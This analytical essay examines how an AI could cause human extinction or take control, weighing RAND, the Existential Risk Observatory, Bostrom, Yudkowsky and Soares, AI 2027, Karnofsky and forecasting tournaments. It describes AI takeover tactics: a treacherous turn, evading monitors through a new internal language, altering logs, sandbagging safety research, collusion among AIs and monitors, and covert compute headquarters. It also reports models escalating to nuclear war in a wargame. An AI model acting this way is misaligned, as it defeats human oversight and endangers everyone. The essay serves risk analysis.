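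The war does not cause the extinction in this story either. The survivors live comfortably under AI rule while the AI systems privately build enough robots to run the economy without them. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate security matters. The AI systems then kill everyone. All the contested steps come before the AI systems take control, and the killing meets no organised resistance.

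### Surrender instead of extermination

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, centres its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, on the possibility that an AI takes control first and causes extinction later. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million, and led to the Dutch surrender. Once an AI had taken control, the Observatory says, it could cause extinction by any method and as slowly as it liked.

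The Observatory also objects that the RAND team considered only three methods, although a superintelligent AI might find others. A reader replied that the Observatory should then describe one. The reader added that the Observatory had changed the subject, because RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone and had not claimed to study loss of control. The reader is right about RAND's scope. But anyone asking whether extinction is possible has to consider loss of control too, and RAND's four requirements do not show how hard it would be to kill people who had already lost the means to resist.

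If control comes first, we can write the chance of extinction by this route as

P(extinction) = P(control) × P(killing everyone | control)

The second factor depends partly on the AI's goals. An AI that had conquered humanity might have no reason to kill anyone, or might still need people to work for it. If it aimed to kill everyone and no longer needed them, most of the difficulty RAND describes would fall under the first factor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post by the researcher David Dalrymple that also separates the two events. He thinks extinction is still 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control is only 1 to 5 years away, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, without any war.

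Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that shows what a study of deadly disasters leaves out. They count three permanent outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and the loss of human influence over the future. Let E be any of these, C a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI, and Q the chance of avoiding all three after such a catastrophe. Then

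P(E) = P(C) · (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The RAND study covers only the part of the first term in which everyone dies. An AI gaining permanent control without such a catastrophe would fall under the second term. A high estimate of Q, based on how many people would survive a plague, does not reduce that term.

The Rotterdam comparison is weaker than the general argument because it greatly understates what the conquest took. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion. The 0.01% figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting and the German army, without which the same number of deaths would hardly have made the Dutch surrender. An AI would need some equivalent of that army before it could conquer a country with so few deaths, and acquiring one would involve many of the contested steps of an open war.

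### Holding power against people who resist

Dutch resistance continued after the surrender. Workers in and around Amsterdam went on strike in February 1941 against the persecution of Jews, and railway workers went on strike in September 1944 to hinder the German army. The Germans crushed the first strike within days. They responded to the second by running trains with their own staff and temporarily blocking food shipments, and around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. The occupation lasted until Allied armies defeated Germany in 1945, but an AI that controlled every country would face no outside armies.

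The German occupiers of the Netherlands depended heavily on the people they ruled. Dutch civil servants maintained the population registers, and Dutch police helped to round people up. With their help, the Germans deported and murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews. The Observatory says in answer to a reader that control makes mass killing easy even with simple technology, and this history supports that claim. But the killing also required many people to carry out orders, and any of them might have refused or sabotaged the work.

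Other occupiers have given up. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan after nine years and the United States after twenty, although each was much stronger than its opponents in open battle. Both had a home country to return to, and voters or leaders who had tired of the war. It isn't clear that either condition would hold for an AI.

An AI ruling an unwilling population would have to uncover plots, protect its machines from sabotage, keep its human officials obedient, put down revolts and prevent anyone from building a rival AI. It would have to keep succeeding at all of this for as long as it wanted to rule. If the chance of a successful revolt is q each year, and the years are independent, the chance that control lasts n years is

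(1 − q)^n

If a revolt against an AI in control had, say, a 2% chance of succeeding each year, the AI would have a 36% chance of keeping control for 50 years and a 13% chance of keeping it for 100. If that yearly chance stayed constant, resistance would almost certainly succeed eventually. The Observatory says there would be no hurry, since an AI could have billions of years to carry out its plans. That would be true only if the yearly chance of a successful revolt fell towards zero.

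The AI's chance of losing control in a given year might well fall over time, because the AI is now the defender and defenders gain from learning. It might read every message, learn from each failed revolt, and raise children who have never known life outside its control. If the chance starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the AI has about an 82% chance of keeping control forever.

How quickly the chance falls probably depends on whether the AI still needs people, as RAND's fourth requirement suggests. Human workers who run its power stations can strike, and killing them would harm the AI itself. Once robots run the stations, a strike achieves nothing and the AI loses a reason to keep people alive. The case for the adversarial bound is therefore good if the AI takes over while it still depends on human labour, and much weaker if it takes over afterwards.

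### Why some forecasters doubt extinction

The difficulty of killing everyone also comes up in the best-known forecasts of AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that participants worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and wrote out their reasons. The extinction question counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, so forecasters could predict extinction without believing that an AI would find every survivor.

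Those who doubted that an AI could do this said that the logistics would be extremely hard and that people would defend themselves. They argued that millions live in very remote places, and that killing them would take great effort and gain the AI little. They also thought that AI might both improve and weaken security. Others answered that there were many possible methods, that an AI might improve itself until it had better ones, and that it might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote places depends partly on the AI's motive, so it would not reassure anyone who expected an AI to kill people as a side effect of using up the resources they live on.

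The median forecasts for 2100 show how much protection the forecasters thought survivors would have. The figures for engineered pathogens come from a separate survey conducted after the tournament.

| Danger and forecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
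| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what people believed, but the superforecasters seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely to end in near-extinction as a nuclear one. Perhaps they reasoned that an AI, unlike fallout, can search for survivors. If they doubted extinction from AI mainly because the population is large and spread out, we would expect the two shares to be closer.

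Doubts about when advanced AI would arrive only partly explain the superforecasters' low forecasts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much as if it did, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%.

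The institute later had 22 people with more extreme views work through their disagreement in what it calls an adversarial collaboration. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the questions and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their minds. Knowing the answer to the best single question that events could settle by 2030 would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point.

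The two groups did agree about a lot. Both thought there was roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. These figures include not only extinction but also the loss of at least half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. We therefore can't tell how much of the sceptics' jump from 0.1% to 30% comes from the longer period and how much from the broader definition of the outcome. Either way, the sceptics did not think human resistance would keep people safe from AI indefinitely.

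Karger suspects that the groups also differ about how fragile the world is and how well regulators respond to danger, which is close to a disagreement about adaptive opposition. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of extinction risk tenfold, to 1%, if an independent evaluator concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance by 2030.

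Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since checked the forecasts on 38 of the shorter-term questions, which had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so their records in this tournament give no reason to prefer the sceptical superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

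## Can speed or surprise settle the outcome before people respond?

People can fight back only if they know that something is wrong and still have time to act. Surprise delays their response because nobody knows that there is an opponent, while speed shortens the time that the harm takes, so people can't act before it is complete even if they know about it. Better detection helps against surprise, but it does little against a harm that takes an hour, which only a defence already in place can stop.

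### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014) relies mainly on surprise. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, divides the scenario into four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. In the second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and grows far more capable. In the third, it secretly prepares by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it needs to. In the fourth, it carries out the plan openly. People could resist during the first three phases, but they don't know there is anything to resist. Bostrom assumes that by the time they find out, the AI is too strong for them.

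*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, explains why careful people might not expect this treacherous turn. Bostrom imagines a world in which self-driving cars and military robots have had fewer accidents as they became smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and large industries depend on further progress. Researchers then test a new AI in a closed environment, see it behave well, and let it out.

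A scheming AI would also behave well in the test. Suppose a trustworthy AI passes 99% of the time and a scheming one passes 98% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the AI is trustworthy by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so the researchers learn almost nothing from it.

Bostrom describes two less obvious versions. In the first, an AI might let its programmers shut it down if it expects them to build a successor with similar goals. It could even malfunction in a way that teaches them a false lesson and makes them trust the next system more. In the second, the AI has no hidden plan at first. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it gives helpful answers and earns money until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Inspections before then could not find a plot because there isn't one yet. If the AI is still too weak to get its way when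 it has the idea, it must hide it, which gives people something to detect.

An AI that prepares in secret also has trouble practising. It can test an attack on copied software, but it has no copy of the American government to practise on, and a trial run against the real one would expose it. It therefore can't test its plan against adapting opponents until it carries the plan out. Surprise attacks by humans have failed for this sort of reason. Japan caught the American fleet unprepared at Pearl Harbor in 1941, but the aircraft carriers were at sea, the fuel stores survived, and Japan lost the war. Surprise lets an attacker act once without opposition, which settles the outcome only if the other side is then unable to respond. Bostrom can assume it would be, because the AI in his scenario is vastly superintelligent by the time it attacks. For a weaker AI, the lack of practice seems a serious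 problem.

### How Sable stays hidden

The fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Sable, spends about three years in something like Bostrom's covert phase. In the story, as summarised in SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 specialised chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Galvanic's engineers are the first people who could stop Sable, and they have installed alarms to catch an AI that is planning to escape. The alarms worked on earlier models, but within an hour Sable's thoughts have shifted into a new internal language. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book as saying that the alarm "fails to fire". Sable solves a few of the problems but avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture, because that would attract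 attention. It also arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen them. When the engineers run that training, they plant Sable's plan in every later copy.

Galvanic's customers then run copies of Sable on their own networks, where their security staff could catch them. The copies steal Sable's weights and acquire 2,000 chips, after which one copy runs continuously with nobody watching. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several ways Sable might do this, including hacking, bank fraud and blackmail, because they think at least one would work. Sable also breaks into Galvanic, replaces a smaller model called Sable-mini with its own design, and alters the logs. Galvanic doesn't notice and releases Sable-mini to the public.

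Over the next five months Sable earns and steals money, befriends lonely people and influences lobbyists. By then it is mainly worried about rival AIs, so it sabotages other companies' models. It can't reach some military laboratories whose computers have no outside connection, so it decides to weaken humanity with a virus while keeping alive the people it still needs. The illness seems mild at first but later turns deadly. Police arrest a researcher at the institute where it emerged, and he says his AI suggested the work. By the time the authorities understand the disease, it has spread around the world.

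Humanity then responds about as well as anyone could hope. Governments devote every suitable chip to designing personal treatments, and researchers halve the computing time per patient within a week. But they rely on Sable-mini, the AI that caused the disease, to design the treatments. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead, and robots soon replace the missing workers.

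Speed decides the outcome only near the end. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself and becomes superintelligent. It develops molecular factories in about a week, and humanity dies soon afterwards. Nobody could organise a defence in that time, and by then Sable also runs most of the machines a defence would need.

The years of preparation are the easiest part of the story to challenge, because theft, fraud and altered logs leave traces. Suppose Sable commits thirty crimes and each has a 5% chance of leading investigators to it. If the chances are independent, Sable stays hidden 21% of the time. With a 1% chance per crime, it stays hidden 74% of the time, so the story depends heavily on how well Sable hides its crimes.

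Yudkowsky and Soares say in a coda that the details of the Sable story are only illustrations, and that their one real prediction is that humanity loses. They compare this to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where you can predict who will win but not the moves. The comparison assumes that Sable's lack of practice wouldn't stop it from winning. Sable has never started a pandemic before, whereas Stockfish's developers have tested it over millions of games with the same rules.

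On the book's website, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether stronger defences would help. Laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and companies could use AI to secure their networks. They think even a massive effort would probably fail, because a superintelligence would find another way, perhaps by founding a cult or buying robots for a secret laboratory. They say the realistic time to stop such an AI is before anyone creates it. That is persuasive about a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one for most of their story, so stronger defences might have stopped the version that escaped. Sable spends three years unable to redesign itself safely, and some military laboratories keep it out by staying disconnected.

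### The race ending of AI 2027

People do notice the danger in the other well-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2027, although their median estimates were later. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the "race" ending everyone dies.

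| When | What the AI does | Who could stop it | Why they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4, OpenBrain's best researcher, secretly sabotages safety research that might expose its goals | The safety team, which finds out and asks for a halt | The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 keeps working after a whistleblower goes to the press | Congress, foreign governments, and an oversight committee of officials and executives | The committee votes 6–4 to continue and accepts some quick fixes |
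| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals | Older AIs that monitor Agent-5, and China, which offers a treaty to pause | The monitors are outdated or in on the plot, and the President thinks America is winning |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials | The officials, who could probably still switch it off | They find it extremely useful, and they dismiss its critics as conspiracy theorists |
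| 2028 | Agent-5 directs the building of robots and weapons | The armed forces, and DeepCent's AI, which sees what is going on | Generals fear China's new weapons, and DeepCent's AI makes a deal with Agent-5 |
| 2029 | Both AIs give way to a joint successor, as part of a peace agreement | International monitors | They see a successful treaty and not the goals behind it |
| 2030 | The successor kills most people with biological weapons and the rest with drones | Hardly anyone | It already controls industry, government and the media |

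In AI 2027, people do notice signs of an AI's preparations, as some critics expect they would. An older AI finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been trying to do it badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. OpenBrain learns this almost three years before the killing starts. But each sign could be a false alarm, and the company could lose its lead if it paused.

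The October vote is a contested step, because the safety team is trying to stop Agent-4 and has to lose for the scenario to continue. But it is executives and officials who defeat the team, mostly because they are worried about China. An AI that is poor at outwitting opponents could benefit from such a vote as easily as one that is good at it. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar point about the later stages, writing that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

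Speed matters mainly inside OpenBrain, where 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as a person. During a month of hearings, each copy has the equivalent of about four years to think. Physical production is much slower, as sceptics say it must be, and people invest in the factories in the meantime. The AIs are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but they have to wait until mid-2030 to strike.

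Something like the adversarial bound holds at one point in the scenario. In December 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but this would be risky because people could probably still "pull the plug". It waits while people hand over more power, until they can no longer shut it down. By 2030 the speed of the attack makes little difference, because the victims have almost nothing left to fight with.

Because the AI waits, it needs a long series of human decisions to go its way. One changed vote would have tied the committee at 5–5. In the alternative "slowdown" ending, which starts from the same vote, humans stay in control. The story also depends on OpenBrain having no close American competitor. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rivals are only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead by the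 start of 2026.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin disputes the scenario's final step, in which everyone is killed with biological weapons. He argues that such an attack is far from certain to succeed, because a world with such advanced technology would also have far better defences than ours, yet only one side in the story seems to get them. He proposes, among other things, giving individuals AI systems that run on their own machines and are loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied, in the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that people in the race ending never work out how to make such an AI. Buterin's objection is strong if people can trust some of their tools. In the race ending they lose that ability in 2027, before the biological attack, so the attack doesn't show whether he is right.

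### Fast and silent pandemics

The pathogens in both stories stay hidden until a large part of the population has caught them. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study, call this a "silent" scenario and distinguish it from a "fast" one. In the fast scenario doctors know about the disease almost at once, but it spreads more quickly than anyone can produce vaccines and drugs. In the silent one infected people look healthy, so nobody starts on a vaccine. (Patel and colleagues also study a pathogen that persists and multiplies in the environment, against which people would need sealed shelters and protective suits.)

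The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) uses the names "Wildfire" and "Stealth" for much the same pair. A Wildfire pandemic is so deadly and contagious that people are justifiably afraid and essential services break down. If staff at power stations and water plants stay at home to save their lives, the whole country may lose electricity and clean water. People have noticed the threat and changed their behaviour to survive, but their reaction adds to the damage. A Stealth pandemic does its harm before anybody reacts, much as HIV could spread for years before its carriers fell ill.

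The two scenarios also call for different defences. For the fast scenario, Patel and colleagues recommend a stockpile of reusable respirators for all essential workers, and enough air-cleaning equipment to give every essential workplace the equivalent of 2.5 air changes per hour. Governments would have to buy both before an outbreak, because factories couldn't make them in time. For the silent scenario, they would add a system that reads genetic material in aircraft waste at ten major international airports and in nose samples from 10,000 volunteers. It could work without anyone having to know in advance which germ to look for, and would process about 145 billion short genetic fragments a day from the waste alone. Early warning matters because the disease spreads exponentially. If infections double every week, finding the outbreak eight weeks sooner means finding it eight doublings earlier,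 when 1/256 as many people have caught it.

Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defences are plausible in all three scenarios, at a cost a single government could afford. They deliberately assume a nearly worst-case pathogen and a nearly best-case society, in which officials act swiftly and the public cooperates. Their conclusion is therefore about whether the equipment could work. A government that ignored the alarm, as OpenBrain's committee did, would benefit little from the equipment.

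None of this requires an AI that acts by itself. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to find the information they needed to start a pandemic alone. His plan is to delay the spread of dangerous knowledge while building systems that detect any new threat and prevent nearly all infections. These systems have to work against attackers nobody suspected, because defenders can't rely on identifying every one of so many possible attackers.

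### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide a measured example of a defence that works at machine speed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule was dangerous in a panic because frantic trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. E-mini trading during the worst half-hour was ten times the normal level.

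The index fell by about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange, CME, stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), a study from the Institute for Financial Markets, notes that the contract reached its lowest price of the day at that moment. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the original program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

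At the average speed of the fall, another five seconds would have lowered the price by only 0.06%, so the pause presumably helped because traders could act during it. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that the safeguard protects against a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. Each sale lowers the price and triggers more of these orders. During the pause, the exchange completed no trades but accepted new orders, so buyers had time to appear before the waiting sell orders went through.

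CME credits the pause with the recovery, but it has an interest in saying so. The timing of the pause is better evidence, and an official advisory committee also thought it had worked well. Still, this was one event, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the pause. FIA reports that far fewer buy and sell orders were waiting in the market afterwards than before, so the market remained fragile.

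The protection also covered only part of the market. Individual shares were also in trouble by 2:45, and the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors. Regulators responded with a trial rule that stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that a five-second pause might be too short after important news.

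CME had decided in advance when trading should stop, so nobody had to outthink the selling program on the day. This is a good answer to the claim that humans are too slow to defend themselves against machines. But the safeguard was a lock, in the terms used earlier, and the program wasn't designed to get around it. A hostile AI that knew what triggered the pause could sell a little more slowly, or attack a market that had no pause. An infection also can't be cancelled the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

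### Nuclear war by accident or haste

An automatic response is much more dangerous when the response is to launch missiles. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a leader who receives a warning may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a false alarm and reported it as one. If his superiors had believed the warning and retaliated, hundreds of millions of people might have died without either side defeating the other. In a crisis like this, both countries are alert and adapt to each other, and each is dangerous because it is ready to respond, so better human resistance would not have lowered the risk.

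An AI could add to this danger by raising a false alarm or giving bad advice under pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

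Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and only that model was told it was a mistake. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation turned both into all-out war. These accidents were so destructive partly because GPT-5.2 had already escalated close to that level. Gemini started the third war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

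Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then attacked on the 19th, just before time ran out. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. This resembles a small treacherous turn, because good behaviour under one set of incentives was a poor guide to behaviour under another. None of the models ever made a concession, even when losing.

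The study is small, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. The deadlines were also just numbers of turns, and the models had no need to hurry. They may have treated the matches as games to win, since every match ended with a winner and nobody really died. The paper is also inconsistent about the accidents, since some footnotes attribute all-out war to GPT-5.2's choice in cases where the main text attributes it to the simulation.

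No humans played, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the researchers described the scenario greatly affected what the models did.

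## Can large numbers of AI copies overwhelm defenders, and can defenders' own AIs stop them?

Even if an AI could neither surprise people nor act before they responded, copies of it might still outnumber them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if the whole world fought back. He therefore disputes the assumption that an AI would lose the fight, not premise 3.

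The AI in Bostrom's scenario wins because it is far smarter than any human. Karnofsky thinks AIs could win even if each were only about as capable as a skilled person working from a computer. He assumes that people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons to other essays.

### Three hundred million workers

Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it, and once training ends, the same chips can run copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that one copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could then run the model for

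10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the American armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and research how to run more copies on each chip.

These inputs describe a model built around 2036. Karnofsky notes that a later date would raise the figure, because developers would have more computing power by then. An earlier date would therefore lower it. If the training run used 10^27 FLOP and each copy still needed the same computing power to run, there would be only about 300,000 copy-years. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the fast-thinking copies of Agent-4 are equivalent to about 15 million people, a twentieth of Karnofsky's number.

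The computing power needed to run each copy is probably the most outdated input. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the computing power they need to do a day of human work depends heavily on the task. If each copy needs ten times as much, the same hardware can run only a tenth as many.

### Who owns the machines?

Running 300 million copies at once would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15, so the copies would need at least 30 million H100s. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, these would use 30 gigawatts, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips are more efficient, but this many copies would still fill enormous data centres, whose owners could cut the power.

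Karnofsky expects people to run most of these copies because doing so is profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well while their numbers grew. Before rebelling, they would need at least one "headquarters" where nobody could shut them down. They might bribe or threaten people into renting property for them, or fake a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing its work. He thinks a fairly small site, perhaps underground, could hold a huge population of AIs.

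The power estimate makes this doubtful. An AI could probably hide a thousand H100s among the ordinary customers of a data centre, but they would run at most 10,000 copies. Ten thousand skilled workers who never sleep could do a lot of damage, but they wouldn't outnumber the defenders. To win by numbers, the AIs would have to rely on the copies that people are running openly. This step would be contested, because people could try to switch those copies off as soon as the rebellion started.

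Karnofsky answers that people who shut down the AIs they distrust also lose the work those AIs were doing, so the AIs at the headquarters might soon produce more than all of humanity. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from grumbling to fighting once they think they can win together. His answer is good if the economy already depends on AI, but much weaker if people can still run the farms and power stations without it.

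Keeping AI rare might not help much either. Karnofsky argues that if people ran human-level AI on only a small share of the world's chips, a single escaped copy could rent or hack some of the rest and run more copies of itself on them. The researcher Carl Shulman calls such chips "dry tinder".

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of one model may cooperate more easily than human rebels because they have the same training and perhaps the same goals. OpenAI's agents cooperated on a small scale when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But copies also have the same blind spots, so if defenders find an input that makes one copy reveal its plans or stop working, they can try it on the others.

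Shared blind spots also limit how much the copies gain by checking one another's judgement. Suppose that n copies each estimate how a government will react to a blackout, and that the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The average of their answers is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With an illustrative correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are as good as about ten independent advisers, and so are 300 million. Numbers help a great deal with work that the copies can divide, such as searching millions of files for software flaws. They help much less with predicting an opponent, which is where premise 2 says that AI is weak.

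An AI could train its copies to differ from one another, but then it would have less reason to trust them. Similarly, AIs from rival companies probably share fewer weaknesses than copies of one model, but also have less reason to cooperate.

Defenders can make the same mistake. If every bank uses the same model to guard its network, a trick that gets past the model at one bank will probably work at all of them.

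### Does more effort on both sides help the attacker?

If AI gives attackers millions of extra workers, it could give defenders millions too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that when both sides invest more, in many conflicts attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

If a country can afford a wall along only half of its border, an invader can go around it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the invader's larger army may achieve less than the smaller one would have. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans took advantage of the gap. Only so many troops can usefully fight in one place, so once defenders hold every point in strength, a larger attacking army has nowhere to use its extra soldiers.

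Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to software. Suppose that a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

For a system with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws the defender finds | Useful flaws, if the attacker makes an equal effort | Useful flaws, if the attacker makes twice the effort |
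|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

This is a good reply to Karnofsky. Once the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws, an attacker has at most ten left to use, no matter how many copies it has. But before that point, an attacker with more copies does much better.

Defenders should gain in the long run if they can cover every point an attacker might use, and if a well-defended point stops the attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is true of missile defence, because too many interceptors would get in each other's way. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, and every missile that isn't stopped hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce one hit on average, and a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred. Swarms of drones might do better than interceptors, because drones can hover around a target and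 coordinate. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, for future work. It is hard to see how a company could anticipate and prevent every careless mistake by an employee, so phishing may favour the attacker however much both sides invest.

The software model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. But two sides that use similar AI may find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. New code would help the attacker by adding flaws that the defender hasn't found yet. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance would clearly favour defenders if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers create new ones.

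History is little help in predicting the balance between offense and defense. Some argue that the balance will stay stable because deaths in conflict show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths do not measure the balance. For example, countries might fight less when attacking is easy, because each is more afraid of the other.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

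A flaw can remain dangerous after the defender finds it, but the model treats it as harmless from that point. Two programmes from 2026 show how unrealistic this assumption is. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. Anthropic wanted them to repair important software before attackers had AI that was as good at hacking.

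The model found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

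Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for all severities that month, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
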